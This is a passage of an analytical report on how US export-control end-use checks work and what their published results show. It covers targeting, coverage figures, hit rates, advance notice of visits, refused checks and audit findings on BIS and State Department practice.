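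A 2020 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General covered fiscal years 2015 to 2017. The auditors interviewed six of BIS's seven specialists and found that they used different targeting methods, with search periods from one month to three years. The auditors also identified checks that met five targeting criteria that were easy to recognize in the data. Specialists had recorded the corresponding reason for the check no more than 66 percent of the time, and some had entered reasons as vague as "compliance". For 46 percent of the 3,106 checks completed in those years, the opening and closing dates were identical, which makes it hard to tell which year's priorities a check was meant to serve.

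The records were also incomplete. BIS had left at least 86 canceled checks out of the data it gave the auditors, and officials said that specialists recorded some selected checks on a shared drive and never entered them in the system. BIS agreed to write procedures, but in 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the resulting guides explained how to enter data and were not detailed enough to help anyone target high-risk shipments.

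The specialists' inconsistent selection is not necessarily bad. In its December 2019 response to a draft of the earlier audit, BIS pointed out that it did provide written guidance. The auditors acknowledged this and added that each specialist had developed methods for a particular region, in most cases over many years. Smuggling through Dubai may look nothing like smuggling through Hong Kong, and a specialist who knows one of them well could easily do better than a checklist.

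Targeting makes the rate very hard to interpret. To correct for it, one needs to know how much more likely the checked shipments were to be diverted than the rest, which can't be estimated without records of how the specialists chose. The search periods alone could shift the results. A distributor has had more time to resell the goods, lose the paperwork or go out of business after five years than after 12 months, so a specialist who picks older shipments will probably get more unfavorable and unverified ratings, even if the companies are equally honest.

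Convenience also affects selection. BIS prefers to have its export control officers make the checks, and each officer covers only certain countries. The U.S. government has named 36 countries where firearms sold to private buyers are at high risk of diversion or misuse, and GAO found in 2025 that no officer covered 26 of them. Most of these 26 are in the Western Hemisphere and Africa, and those two regions accounted for 42 percent of the firearms license applications that Commerce approved in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. BIS can send other staff to these places, but if it makes more checks where access is easy, the checked group may be less risky than one would expect from a program described as targeted, and for some goods it may be no riskier than average.

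### Coverage depends on the population

Coverage is the share of a population of transactions that receives a check. The published figures are all low, but they differ by a factor of hundreds:

| Checks | Population | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 428 by Commerce, fiscal 2000–2002 | 7,680 licenses approved for countries of concern | 5.6% |
| 281 by State, fiscal 2021 | 19,125 authorizations and requests | 1.5% |
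| 642 by BIS, fiscal 2020–2024 | 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong | 0.007% |

The China figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). The share of exports that BIS selected for post-shipment verification each year ranged from 0.0031 percent in fiscal 2022 (62 of about 2 million) to 0.0125 percent in fiscal 2023 (238 of 1.9 million).

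On these figures, coverage was about 800 times higher twenty years ago than it has been recently for China, but nearly all of the difference comes from the denominator. GAO divided by licenses, while the inspector general divided by every export in the customs data, including goods that need no license. The number of checks hardly changed. Commerce made about 143 post-shipment checks a year in all the countries of concern in the early 2000s, and BIS selected about 128 a year for China and Hong Kong alone in the recent period.

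GAO's figure of 5.6 percent is slightly too high as a share of licenses checked, because some of the 428 checks concerned items that exporters had shipped without a license. A license can also cover several shipments, so the share of shipments checked would be lower still.

In its Russia audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General wrote that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported each year, and that such a low share gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. BIS objected to using all exports as the denominator because the vast majority are outside its jurisdiction, so it could not check them. It added that many others, such as agricultural goods, carry too little risk to justify a national security check, and that many have no connection to Russia. BIS also cited its small staff.

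The inspector general replied that none of this reduced the need for a better way to find and review high-risk shipments, and that scarce staff made a systematic method more important. The auditors did not change their figure, and in June, three months after BIS sent its objection, they published the China percentages calculated the same way.

BIS has the stronger argument about the denominator, because a percentage that falls whenever farmers sell more soybeans to China is not a useful measure of export enforcement. But the inspector general is right that this does not show that BIS checks enough shipments. To show that, BIS would need to estimate how many shipments are within its jurisdiction and carry a serious risk of diversion. Its reply gave no such estimate, and BIS also rejected a recommendation to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check.

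The choice of population changes what a diversion rate measures. Suppose that 100 shipments of licensed electronics reach Russia in a year through foreign distributors, and that no other exports are diverted. The prevalence of diversion is then 0.005 percent among 2 million exports of all kinds, and 0.5 percent among the 20,000 that are licensed. If 1,000 of the licensed shipments are electronics bound for distributors in countries known as transit routes, and all 100 diversions are among them, the prevalence in that group is 10 percent. The first rate describes US trade as a whole, the second concerns how well the licensing system works, and the third is the most relevant to someone trying to keep electronics out of Russian missiles.

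If officials checked some of these shipments and found that 20 percent had been diverted, that would be 4,000 times the true rate for all exports, 40 times the true rate for licensed shipments and only twice the true rate for electronics sent to the transit countries. The usual argument is therefore almost certainly correct about exports in general, but few people need an end-use check to know that, since most exports are goods that nobody would bother to divert.

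The argument is much weaker for the shipments that policymakers worry about, such as those of the 50 items on the Common High Priority List, which BIS and its allies drew up because Russia seeks them for its weapons. Every shipment of such an item to a transit country looks somewhat suspicious, so the checked shipments may not differ much from the unchecked ones. The checked shipments could even be diverted less often, because a smuggler who knows that officials look for unfamiliar buyers and odd routes can use an established company and an ordinary route.

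### Why a high hit rate does not prove effectiveness

In its response to the Russia audit, BIS noted that almost 20 percent of the checks targeted at Russia and Belarus were non-favorable, and wrote that this "demonstrates the effectiveness of end-use checks that were conducted". The share is correct, although about seven in ten of those results were unverified. It supports the conclusion that the checks led officials to some violators and to a larger number of companies they could not vouch for. It does not establish whether the targeting was good or whether the checks caught much of the diversion to Russia.

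Two hypothetical populations of 50,000 shipments each can produce the same hit rate for opposite reasons. Officials check 500 shipments in each. For simplicity, we assume that every check correctly shows whether the shipment was diverted, and that officials rate a check unfavorable only when they find diversion.

| | Rare diversion, good targeting | Common diversion, no useful targeting |
|---|---|---|
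| Diverted shipments | 500 | 10,000 |
| Prevalence | 1% | 20% |
| Diversions found in 500 checks | 100 | 100 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 20% |
| Diversions not found | 400 | 9,900 |

Where diversion is rare, the shipments officials chose to check were 20 times as likely to be diverted as the average shipment, and the checks found a fifth of all diversion. Where diversion is common, the officials did no better than random selection and missed 99 percent of it. An annual report that gave only the number of checks and the hit rate would be identical in both cases. Many intermediate combinations would also produce the same report, such as a prevalence of 5 percent with checked shipments four times as likely to be diverted as the average.

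BIS offered the 20 percent rate as proof of success, but its auditors at the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General took the opposite view, describing it in reply as "a lower unfavorable rate". Neither compared it with anything, and there is no basis for calling it high or low without an estimate of how common violations are among similar shipments that BIS did not check.

The yearly results have the same ambiguity. BIS completed 174 of these checks in fiscal 2022 and rated 2 unfavorable, or about 1 percent. In fiscal 2023 it completed 502 and rated 36 unfavorable, or 7 percent. The specialists may have become better at recognizing suspicious shipments as they learned how Russian buyers operated. There may also have been more to find, because the strict controls dated only from February 2022 and smugglers needed time to set up new routes. Either explanation predicts a rising rate,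 but the first would be a success for BIS and the second a growing problem.

Treating the hit rate as a measure of performance could also distort which companies officials choose to check. They could raise the rate most easily by returning to companies with a bad record or picking ones that seldom answer letters. They would learn little from most of these visits that they didn't already suspect, and would have fewer checks left for established distributors that have never attracted attention.

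## What an announced visit can miss

A company may pass an end-use check after reselling its American night vision goggles, or fail one even though it keeps every pair in a locked room. Sensitivity and specificity describe how often officials avoid these errors. Sensitivity is the probability that they rate a check unfavorable when the item has been diverted. Specificity is the probability that they do not rate it unfavorable when the item has not been diverted. If officials check 50 diverted shipments and rate 20 of them unfavorable, sensitivity is 40 percent. If they also check 200 undiverted shipments and rate 10 unfavorable, specificity is 95 percent. Both terms apply only to checks made after shipment.

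Measuring sensitivity directly would require a set of shipments already known to be diverted, along with the ratings officials had given them. Auditors have instead studied how officials carry out the checks. For a visit to expose a diversion, officials must go to the place where the goods should be, examine them, recognize that something is wrong and reflect it in the rating. If officials did each of these four steps correctly 80 percent of the time, sensitivity would be only 41 percent. The 80 percent is an invented figure, used to illustrate how modest weaknesses at several steps can combine into a large one.

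### Favorable ratings for goods nobody saw

GAO's 2004 audit is old but unusually detailed about the visits. GAO staff read the trip reports and cables from 428 post-shipment checks that Commerce completed in eight countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. They also visited or interviewed 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and watched a team at work in Russia. They surveyed the 35 agents still in the job who had made such trips, and 26 replied.

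Agents rated 62 checks favorable without seeing the item, about 18 percent of all favorable ratings. In some cases the item was portable and out of the building. In others the company had used it up, built it into another product, or stored it somewhere other than the address on the license.

In January 2003, for example, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras, which can inspect power lines or watch troops at night. The company used them for sales demonstrations around the country, and all but one were away. The agents accepted the company's account and gave a favorable rating.

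Commerce's guidelines partly allowed this. They required a visit to the company but let agents inspect either the goods or the records of what had happened to them. However, they defined a favorable check as one in which the item was at the location on the license, which is hard to reconcile with some of the 62.

Agents made 104 of the 428 checks at the importer's office rather than the end user's site, and rated 57 of these favorable. An Indian importer, for instance, had sold its thermal cameras to other companies, and agents relied on the importer's word that the buyers were following the license. GAO does not report how many of the 57 are also among the 62 favorable checks in which agents did not see the item. Depending on the overlap, between 18 and 34 percent of favorable ratings came from checks in which agents did not see the item, did not visit the end user, or both.

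However, agents do not seem to have treated visiting an importer as equivalent to visiting the user. They rated 55 percent of the importer checks favorable, compared with about 91 percent of the rest. Importers may have been less reliable companies, but it is at least as likely that agents often recognized that the visit had not settled the question.

### Finding the goods but missing the misuse

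Even an agent who finds the item may not learn how the company uses it. Nearly all the licenses for countries of concern carried conditions. A license for chipmaking equipment might limit how small the features on the chips could be, and one for a chemical might allow its use only in making medicines. Nine of the 25 companies told GAO that US officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify compliance.

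Asking would not always have helped, because only five of the 25 companies had a copy of the conditions. When auditors asked one Indian company for its copy, it gave them the sales contract, which it believed contained the conditions. Such a company can break the conditions unknowingly and truthfully tell an agent that it knows of no violation.

More than three-fourths of the agents who replied to the survey had also received no technical training in electronics, telecommunications, information security, sensors and lasers, marine systems or space propulsion. These fields accounted for 89 percent of the checks in countries of concern.

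The lack of training probably mattered less for detecting missing goods than that figure suggests, since an agent can match a computer's serial number without understanding the computer. It matters more for detecting misuse. About two-thirds of the agents found it easy to assess compliance for digital computers, general electrical equipment and machine tools, but about three-fourths did not find it easy for toxic chemicals, information systems or pathogens.

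Commerce could carry out better checks when it brought in specialists. In February 2003, a team of engineers spent a day studying a license for semiconductor manufacturing tools, then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied.

### Commerce's reply and later changes

Commerce disagreed that its checks gave only limited assurance and argued that GAO had overstated their role. It wrote that a post-shipment check confirms delivery and use "at one point in time" and cannot police license conditions for years afterward. Commerce also had other tools, such as prosecutions and reviews of a buyer's licensing history. The checks informed later licensing decisions too. For example, the department had recently denied an application because a check showed that the end user was diverting crime control items to China.

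GAO answered that Commerce's guidance from June 2000 called the checks the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export. Commerce officials had also told GAO that other sources, such as industry leads, mattered more in licensing decisions. GAO agreed that the checks should not be judged in isolation, but it kept its conclusion.

Commerce's argument is a fair defense of the program, since a tool can be useful without catching everything. But it also gives good reason not to read much into a favorable rating, because a check that is valid for one day doesn't show what happened on other days.

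Commerce also conceded that the specific checks the auditors had criticized should not have been rated favorable. Under a protocol it had introduced in June 2003, agents would have rated them "limited", "unfavorable" or "not conclusive". If Commerce had applied this standard to all 62 checks in which agents did not see the items, the favorable share in countries of concern would have fallen from 82 to about 68 percent, even though no company had acted differently.

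Commerce later revised its agent manual, checklist and training. It now counts a visit as successful only if the agent can check the license conditions, and it requires exporters to give end users the conditions in writing. GAO closed all three of its recommendations as implemented. The percentages from 2000 to 2002 are therefore a poor guide to how officers conduct visits today.

A May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found a different weakness in checks related to Russia and Belarus. In 111 of the 157 files reviewed, or 71 percent, specialists had not entered shipping records or other supporting evidence in the case management system. When the auditors asked, they supplied more documents for 79 of the 111 checks. For seven checks they could find nothing, not even the trip report. Specialists also sometimes failed to send photographs, emails or shipping documents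 to the supervisors who decided the final ratings.

An incomplete file does not mean that the officer made a poor visit. These files are also little evidence of missed diversion, because BIS had rated only 25 of the 157 checks favorable. At least 86 of the incomplete files must therefore be from unfavorable or unverified checks, and the missing records make it harder to confirm that those companies deserved their ratings.

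The visitor's interests could also affect the result. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, Commerce's trade promotion officers made 14 of the department's 310 firearms checks, according to GAO. In 11 of the 14, the officer who conducted or helped with the check was also responsible for recruiting buyers from that country for a large American gun trade show. Twice, the officer registered the end users as delegates to the show while completing the checks on them. These officers may have been fair, but an unfavorable rating would have worked against their main job. Any bias in so few checks would barely change the overall rate.

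### Blue Lantern checks without a visit

State Department officials sometimes complete a post-shipment check without visiting the end user. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (2011) examined Blue Lantern checks in Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The auditors obtained the cables for 13 post-shipment checks of military equipment, eight selected at random and five by judgment. In 10 of the 13, embassy officials did not visit the end user, though in five of those 10 they visited an intermediary company. Most of the time, they contacted the foreign government to confirm receipt and went no further because State's instructions did not require it.

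Thirteen checks are too few to estimate how often this happened elsewhere, and GAO did not claim that they were representative. But the cases show how much a favorable rating can depend on trusting the recipient. In one, State asked its embassy in the United Arab Emirates to visit the military, verify the serial numbers of a shipment of night vision devices, and confirm that the devices were secure and in proper use. Fourteen months later, the military faxed the embassy to confirm that everything had arrived, but did not mention how the devices were being used.

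State closed two of the 13 cases as favorable before the end user had the goods. In one, an intermediary was still holding a thermal camera meant for the Emirati armed forces. In the other, US customs officers were holding more than 100 firearms bound for the royal court of Oman.

State objected that it had confirmed both deals were genuine, which was a legitimate purpose of a check. The camera was being held until a second one arrived so that workers could install both at a presidential palace, and the Omani importer later confirmed in writing that it had delivered the guns. State also considered a written assurance sufficient when a government had a good record. GAO replied that in both cases State had explicitly asked the embassy to verify receipt, and that the embassy had reported it could not.

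State may well have been right about both buyers, but a favorable rating in these cases meant that State believed the deal was honest, not that anyone had found the goods in the right hands. Trust in governments also has limits. State had told Congress in 2007 that Kuwait had lost 115 night vision devices bought from the US government.

Delays weakened other checks. State asked its embassy in Qatar to find a shipment of night vision devices that had left the United States three years earlier. By then the commercial buyer had moved, and officials could not account for the devices. In Saudi Arabia, an official tried to inventory 766 devices more than three years after the first of them shipped, but the military had already issued them to units across the country. Two months later, the embassy had written confirmation of where all but 128 were.

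The Defense Department, which monitors arms that the US government itself sells, kept a much closer watch on similar equipment. In early 2011, its staff spent five weeks visiting 29 locations to check the serial numbers of more than 4,000 night vision devices held by the Saudi National Guard. The State Department did not check any Gulf shipment of such devices more than once in fiscal years 2005 to 2010.

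Even with the Defense Department's method, staff did not see many of the devices. The department's records for August 2011 covered 10,549 night vision devices in the Gulf countries. Of these, 50 were lost and 2,521, or 24 percent, had not been available for staff to observe. Most of the unobserved devices were in Saudi Arabia, and many were presumably in ordinary use by soldiers. But any devices that an army had sold would also have been unavailable.

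GAO recommended that State require a visit to the end user whenever it requests a post-shipment check. State refused, saying a visit might not always be necessary, appropriate or feasible. In 2016, GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. State did say it tries to verify night vision devices physically whenever possible.

### What advance notice changes

Even when officials visit the end user, the company usually knows they are coming. GAO reports that BIS's Sentinel teams must schedule their checks weeks in advance, and some host governments insist on notice or limit where officials can go.

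Announcing a visit probably keeps some honest companies from failing a check. The manager who knows where the goods went can be present, with the invoices ready and the demonstration cameras back from the field. If the agents had visited the Russian camera company unannounced, they might have found a locked door and learned nothing.

An announced visit also gives a dishonest company time to prepare, and how much that helps depends on the goods. A large machine tool bolted to a factory floor is hard to bring back after a sale, so if officials find the right machine with the right serial number, it has almost certainly been there for some time. Finding portable goods, such as cameras, firearms and computer chips, is much weaker evidence, because the company may have lent them out and recalled them for the visit, or borrowed identical ones. Serial numbers make substitution harder, but only if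 officials have the original list and compare it with the items, not just with the boxes. Chemicals and other consumables leave little to inspect, and a company can give away a copy of controlled software while keeping the original.

Advance notice makes misuse harder to detect even when the goods never move. Suppose a factory uses an American machine tool for forbidden military work on one working day in ten. An inspector who arrives unannounced on a random working day has a 10 percent chance of seeing the military work. With notice, the chance is close to zero, because the factory can schedule civilian work for that day. Production records might still expose the misuse, but the company usually decides which records to show.

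The date of the visit also matters. Officials who come a week after delivery will miss a resale a month later, but if they wait three years, they may be unable to tell a resale from an office move. The program's sensitivity therefore depends on when the visit and the resale happen. The same officer could have a good chance of catching a distributor that sold everything on arrival and almost none of catching one that waited until after the check.

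### Announced and unannounced inspections elsewhere

Food inspections in Finland suggest how much results can change when inspectors announce a visit. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* compares announced and unannounced inspections of food producers, which inspectors grade from A (the best) to D. Inspectors gave an A in 50.6 percent of announced inspections and 37.8 percent of unannounced ones. They gave a C in 6.5 percent of announced inspections and 16.2 percent of unannounced ones.

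If notice caused the whole difference, announced inspections led to a C only about 40 percent as often as they would have without notice. This probably overstates the effect of notice, because inspectors may prefer to surprise businesses they already distrust, in which case some of the gap reflects the businesses themselves. The pattern also did not hold for dairies, which earned an A in 68.1 percent of unannounced inspections and 66.1 percent of announced ones.

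The details suggest that preparation explains part of the difference. The three largest gaps between announced and unannounced inspections concerned the display of the previous inspection report, hygiene in food storage, and staff clothing, all of which a business can put right the day before a visit. Poor grades for storage hygiene were about nine times as common in unannounced inspections. By analogy, advance notice of an end-use check should matter most when a company can fix the problem quickly, such as by returning borrowed cameras to their shelf, and least when it has sold a heavy machine abroad. We cannot estimate the size of either effect from the Finnish percentages.

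American nursing homes are less useful for this comparison because their inspections are normally unannounced. *Nursing Home Surveyor and Survey Team Characteristics Across States* (Skinner and Stevenson, 2025) describes inspectors who arrive unannounced, interview residents and staff, review records and observe care. They therefore don't rely only on what management chooses to show them. An export control officer who sees only the manager and the paperwork has fewer ways to detect a lie.

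Inspections can also improve behavior without measuring it well. *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* examined nursing home residents in the path of Hurricane Ian. Residents of homes with overdue safety inspections had a higher risk of hospitalization after the storm, though not of death. Among homes with up-to-date inspections, whether the home had passed made no detectable difference to either outcome. Homes may prepare better when they expect an inspector, but those with overdue inspections may also have differed in other ways, so the study does not prove deterrence. The prospect of an end-use check might likewise discourage diversion, even if the check's rating is a poor guide to whether diversion took place.

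Inspectors can announce what they will inspect without saying whom they will visit or when. According to *Publication of inspection frameworks*, the Dutch health inspectorate announces that it will inspect a particular subject, such as hygiene in operating theaters, over the coming months, then visits individual providers without warning. If the host government agreed, BIS could similarly announce that it would check distributors of certain electronics in a country during the next quarter, without naming the companies or dates. Companies would have a reason to keep their records in order, but less opportunity to stage what inspectors see.

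### Unfavorable ratings without diversion

Many of State's reasons for an unfavorable rating can apply when nobody has diverted anything. An exporter may have left a company off the license through a clerical mistake, and derogatory information may be years old or concern a different transaction. According to GAO, State will probably close a case as unfavorable if the parties merely appear untrustworthy.

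An unfavorable rating can be justified even if nothing was diverted, since an insecure storeroom is a good reason to withhold a license for missiles. But when such ratings are used to count diversions, they are false positives and lower specificity.

State's results give a rough idea of how low specificity might be. State recorded 18 unauthorized re-exports and retransfers among 1,185 closed cases over five years. If those were the only diversions, State rated about 372 of the other 1,167 cases unfavorable, for a specificity of 68 percent. If half of those 372 cases also involved a diversion that State could not establish, specificity would be 81 percent. Both figures are approximate because the totals include pre-license checks.

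The BIS rating is much more specific because it leaves out most inconclusive checks. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 38 were unfavorable. Even if none of those 38 involved diversion, specificity in this group would be at least 93 percent, provided that the favorable ratings were correct.

This advantage comes with lower sensitivity. BIS will usually classify a smuggler who gives a false address and disappears as unverified, so its unfavorable rate leaves out that diversion. State would count the same smuggler as unfavorable, but it would also count an honest firm that had moved if officials couldn't confirm that the firm existed.

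Officials have not always regarded an unfavorable rating as proof of diversion. In the early 2000s, a senior Commerce official told GAO that such a rating was the opinion of two individuals, not a position that government agencies had reviewed and approved. Commerce had recorded 81 unfavorable post-shipment checks worldwide in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, and officials said that no closed enforcement case had begun with one. The ratings may still have been right, since investigations take years and foreign companies are hard to prosecute, but for most of them nobody had established whether a diversion had taken place.

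## Checks that are refused, limited or never carried out

Commerce agents can make arrests and execute warrants in the United States, but GAO noted in its 2004 audit that they cannot conduct an investigation during a check abroad. They depend on the company to let them in, and in some countries they also depend on the government.

Many checks produce no result. The company may refuse, or its government may block or delay the visit. Refusals and blocked visits usually appear in the ratings. If BIS has no officer nearby, nobody may request a check, and the figures won't include it. BIS may also approve a check and never carry it out, which leaves the case open in its system without a rating.

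### Access in four countries in 2003

GAO compared the access that US officials had in China, India, Russia and Hong Kong. The license counts in the table are for dual-use exports in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. GAO did not include Hong Kong among its countries of concern, so the table has no license count for Hong Kong.

| Destination | Licenses approved | Access for US officials |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2,644 | Government set procedures for visits and limited the number each year |
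| India | 2,110 | Government refused access to some facilities and items, then in May 2003 opened every facility requested |
| Russia | 824 | No notice to the government and no limit on types of item, though some state bodies wanted advance clearance |
| Hong Kong | – | No notice to the government and no limit on items |

China and India, the two countries that restricted access, received 62 percent of the licenses Commerce approved for countries of concern. The favorable results from those years therefore provide the least information about the countries that received most of the licensed goods.

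The table also shows how quickly access can change. India gave agents more access within months. Agents could always make their checks in Russia in 2003, but Russia had stopped cooperating by 2022.

### China from 2004 to 2026

In September 2003, a Chinese commerce ministry official told GAO that the two governments were negotiating to widen the range of items open to checks. The governments reached an understanding on end-use visits in 2004, but it did not secure steady access. Former BIS officials said that the ministry had historically obstructed checks, according to *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). Axelrod (2023), who then led export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that before October 2022 China had allowed no checks for over two years.

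Under a policy BIS introduced on October 7, 2022, a foreign government has 60 days after BIS requests a check to make it possible. If it does not, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List, which generally means exporters need a license to supply it and may well be denied one.

The policy pressures a government by threatening its companies. BIS changed its regulations on the same day to allow this, in *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022). BIS can now add a company to the Entity List because of circumstances "outside of its own control", such as a government that keeps preventing a check. The same rule added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including several universities and the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. For parties already listed, the second 60-day period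 began immediately, according to *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. That period therefore ended in early December.

Cooperation improved around then. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said in early December that the Chinese ministry had been "more forthcoming", but warned that he had seen such changes of attitude before. Later that month, BIS took 26 Chinese parties off the Unverified List after completing checks on them, Export Compliance Daily reported. It removed another 27 in August 2023 (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). Axelrod testified that BIS completed more than 130 checks at Chinese companies in fiscal 2023, a record.

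In December 2022, BIS moved nine Russian companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List because the Russian government had not cooperated. These were the first listings under the new rule, according to the legal site LexBlog. By January 2024, BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to an official cited in *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

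The best figures for China before and after the policy come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). They count the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong together:

| Fiscal year | Verifications approved |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
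| 2024 | 174 |

BIS planned an average of 77 checks a year in the first three years and 206 in the last two, but these figures don't show how many it completed. Hong Kong may account for many of the checks planned in the early years. The record 130 checks completed in fiscal 2023 also overstate the new usual level, because Axelrod said they cleared a backlog of more than two years. Still, BIS approved twice as many checks in 2024 as in 2020, so the increase was not due only to the backlog.

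Axelrod credited the deadlines, and the timing supports this, since the first companies cleared their checks just as they were about to become eligible for the Entity List. But China also lifted its coronavirus restrictions that winter, and Axelrod later said that cooperation had been better since the lockdowns ended, according to *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (The Star, 2024).

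The claim that China allowed no checks before the policy is also doubtful. The rule BIS published on October 7 removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because BIS had been able to verify them. A company normally has to pass a check to come off the list, so either some checks had gone ahead or BIS had verified these nine in another way. The deadlines probably explain much of the burst of checks in late 2022, but it is less clear how much they contributed to the higher numbers of 2023 and 2024.

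In 2026, lawmakers asked David Peters, who now leads export enforcement at BIS, whether China was delaying checks. He said he had "not yet seen evidence" that it was blocking requests for extended periods, according to New Kerala. His answer is only mildly reassuring, because BIS managers did not know how many of their checks in China were overdue until the inspector general's auditors told them.

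The threat behind the deadlines has also weakened. By July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List for eight months, and Legis1, which covers Congress, expected the freeze to last at least through the fall because of a trade agreement with China. BIS could presumably still put a company on the milder Unverified List, but a government risks little by ignoring the second deadline while the freeze lasts.

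### Countries without an officer

No export control officer covers 26 of the 36 countries at high risk for firearms diversion, but BIS can still have other staff make checks there. According to GAO, officers made about 55 percent of BIS's firearms checks in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, Sentinel teams from the United States made 38 percent, and diplomatic staff made the other 7 percent.

Sentinel teams know export law but usually don't know the country they are visiting. They generally travel only between May and September, after BIS has received its annual budget and set aside money for the trips. They seldom make pre-license checks, because they cannot arrange a visit within BIS's 14-day limit.

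Diplomats, who generally have no investigative experience, therefore do many of the pre-license checks in these countries. BIS has no formal agreement with the diplomats' employers. BIS officials told GAO that they find a contact at the embassy and ask for help as a "favor". They also said that pre-license checks tend to carry the most risk, since the goods cannot ship without a favorable result.

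Diplomatic staff made firearms checks in 12 countries, and in eight of those they made every firearms check. Eight of the 12 countries were under a US arms embargo or at high risk of firearms diversion. Trade-promotion officers made their 14 checks in ten countries, and in six of those nobody else made a firearms check for BIS.

At least twice, foreign nationals employed by the trade-promotion service checked firearms on their own in a country that is now on the high-risk list. BIS policy allows this only in extraordinary circumstances and with an exception from BIS. Neither BIS nor the service knew this had happened.

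In 2018, BIS officials told GAO that they were well aware of the risk of gun trafficking in Latin America and that their workload would grow when Commerce took over firearms exports. Commerce first requested money for officers in the region in its fiscal 2025 budget, asking for two in Central and South America and none in Africa.

BIS may get more officers. In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that a larger budget would let him raise their number from 12 to 30, according to *BIS head defends budget hike request* (Axios, 2025). The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General wrote in May 2026 that Congress had recently provided money for more officers. In the 2026 hearing, a member of Congress still put the number at 11.

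### Approved checks that nobody made

The inspector general's auditors reported in June 2026 that 99 of the 642 verifications approved for China and Hong Kong were still open in the case system, and that BIS had never conducted 23 of the 99. Those 23 covered goods worth about $1.75 million, more than half of it in three shipments.

The auditors blamed poor oversight. The case system cannot flag overdue checks, so supervisors have to open each record to find them. The auditors recommended that supervisors confirm that specialists tell officers to make the visits, which suggests that some requests never reached an officer.

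When BIS learned of the 23 missed checks, it flagged the Chinese companies for extra scrutiny before they could receive more US goods. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a company can come under suspicion because BIS forgot to visit it.

BIS had conducted most of the other 76 checks, but specialists had yet to rate them and send them to a supervisor. Half had been open for more than a year. In at least 13, the results were bad enough that specialists should have added the Chinese parties to the internal watch list, but they had not. Bad results were therefore missing from the ratings even when an officer had made the visit.

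More than 23 checks may have gone without a visit, because the auditors looked only at open records. The 23 would not include a check that BIS closed as unverified after China blocked the visit.

BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce export controls on China. It argued that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement and blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses.

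### Is refusal a sign of diversion?

A distributor that has sold its American electronics to a Russian arms maker has a reason to refuse an official's visit, because it can't show the goods. An honest distributor has good reason to agree, because a refusal can put it on a watch list and lead its American suppliers to stop selling to it. Diverters should therefore refuse more often than honest companies, so a refusal is evidence of diversion.

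But honest companies also have reasons to refuse or fail to respond. A Chinese company may be unable to admit US officials without its ministry's approval. A manufacturer may want to protect a customer's unreleased designs on the factory floor. A small importer may have closed or moved since the shipment, or the exporter may have typed its address wrong. When BIS cannot find a company, it lists the case as "unrelated to the cooperation of the foreign party", although it might also be unable to find a smuggler's front company.

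How strongly a refusal suggests diversion depends on how much more often diverters refuse than honest companies do. Suppose officials try to check 200 shipments, of which 20 were diverted. Half of the diverters refuse, and so do 5 percent of the honest companies. That makes 19 refusals, 10 from diverters and 9 from honest companies, so a refusal raises the probability of diversion from 10 percent to 53 percent. That is easily enough to justify delaying the next license, but counting every refusal as a diversion would be wrong nearly half the time.

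If a government blocks visits to all companies alike, a blocked visit is not evidence about any one of them. There is a little evidence on this from China. Estevez said, in a story by Reuters reporter Shepardson, that BIS removed 25 of 28 entities from the Unverified List after checks in late 2022. His count differs slightly from the 26 Chinese parties in the December announcement. That is 89 percent, compared with about 75 percent favorable results among some 1,151 BIS checks in around 54 countries. So these companies did at least as well as the others BIS checked, even though most had probably been listed because their government blocked visits.

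This is only weak evidence that the blocked companies were honest, because they had months to prepare and the Chinese ministry could have arranged the easiest visits first. It is also no evidence about companies that themselves refuse checks. But it does count against treating every company whose government blocks checks as a probable diverter.

The penalty for refusing a check also affects how suspicious a refusal is. If there is no penalty, many honest companies will refuse just to avoid the trouble. If refusing can put a company on the Entity List, most honest companies will cooperate when they can, so a refusal is more suspicious. But a favorable rating may then be less reliable, because some diverters will accept the visit and borrow or buy back the goods for the day.

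### Leaving missing results out of the rate

In the example with 200 shipments, officials complete 181 checks, ten of them on diverted shipments. Even if officials recognize all ten, the diversion rate among completed checks is 5.5 percent, while the true share is 10 percent. Checking more shipments would not correct this, because diverters would still refuse more often than others. If a government had instead blocked half of the 200 visits at random and nobody had refused, officials would on average have found ten diversions in 100 checks, which matches the true share.

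The rate can also be too high if most of the missing companies are honest importers that moved or closed, because diverters will then make up too large a share of the completed checks.

The effect of leaving out missing checks therefore depends on why they are missing. The 23 forgotten checks in China and Hong Kong probably matter least, since BIS's record-keeping has no obvious connection with whether a company resold its goods. Refusals and some of the results that officials could not resolve are much more likely to distort the rate. In the early 2000s, Commerce's "inconclusive" rating covered cases where an importer did not reply and cases where an item's serial number did not match the manufacturer's. Dropping the inconclusive checks would have discarded some of the best evidence of diversion.

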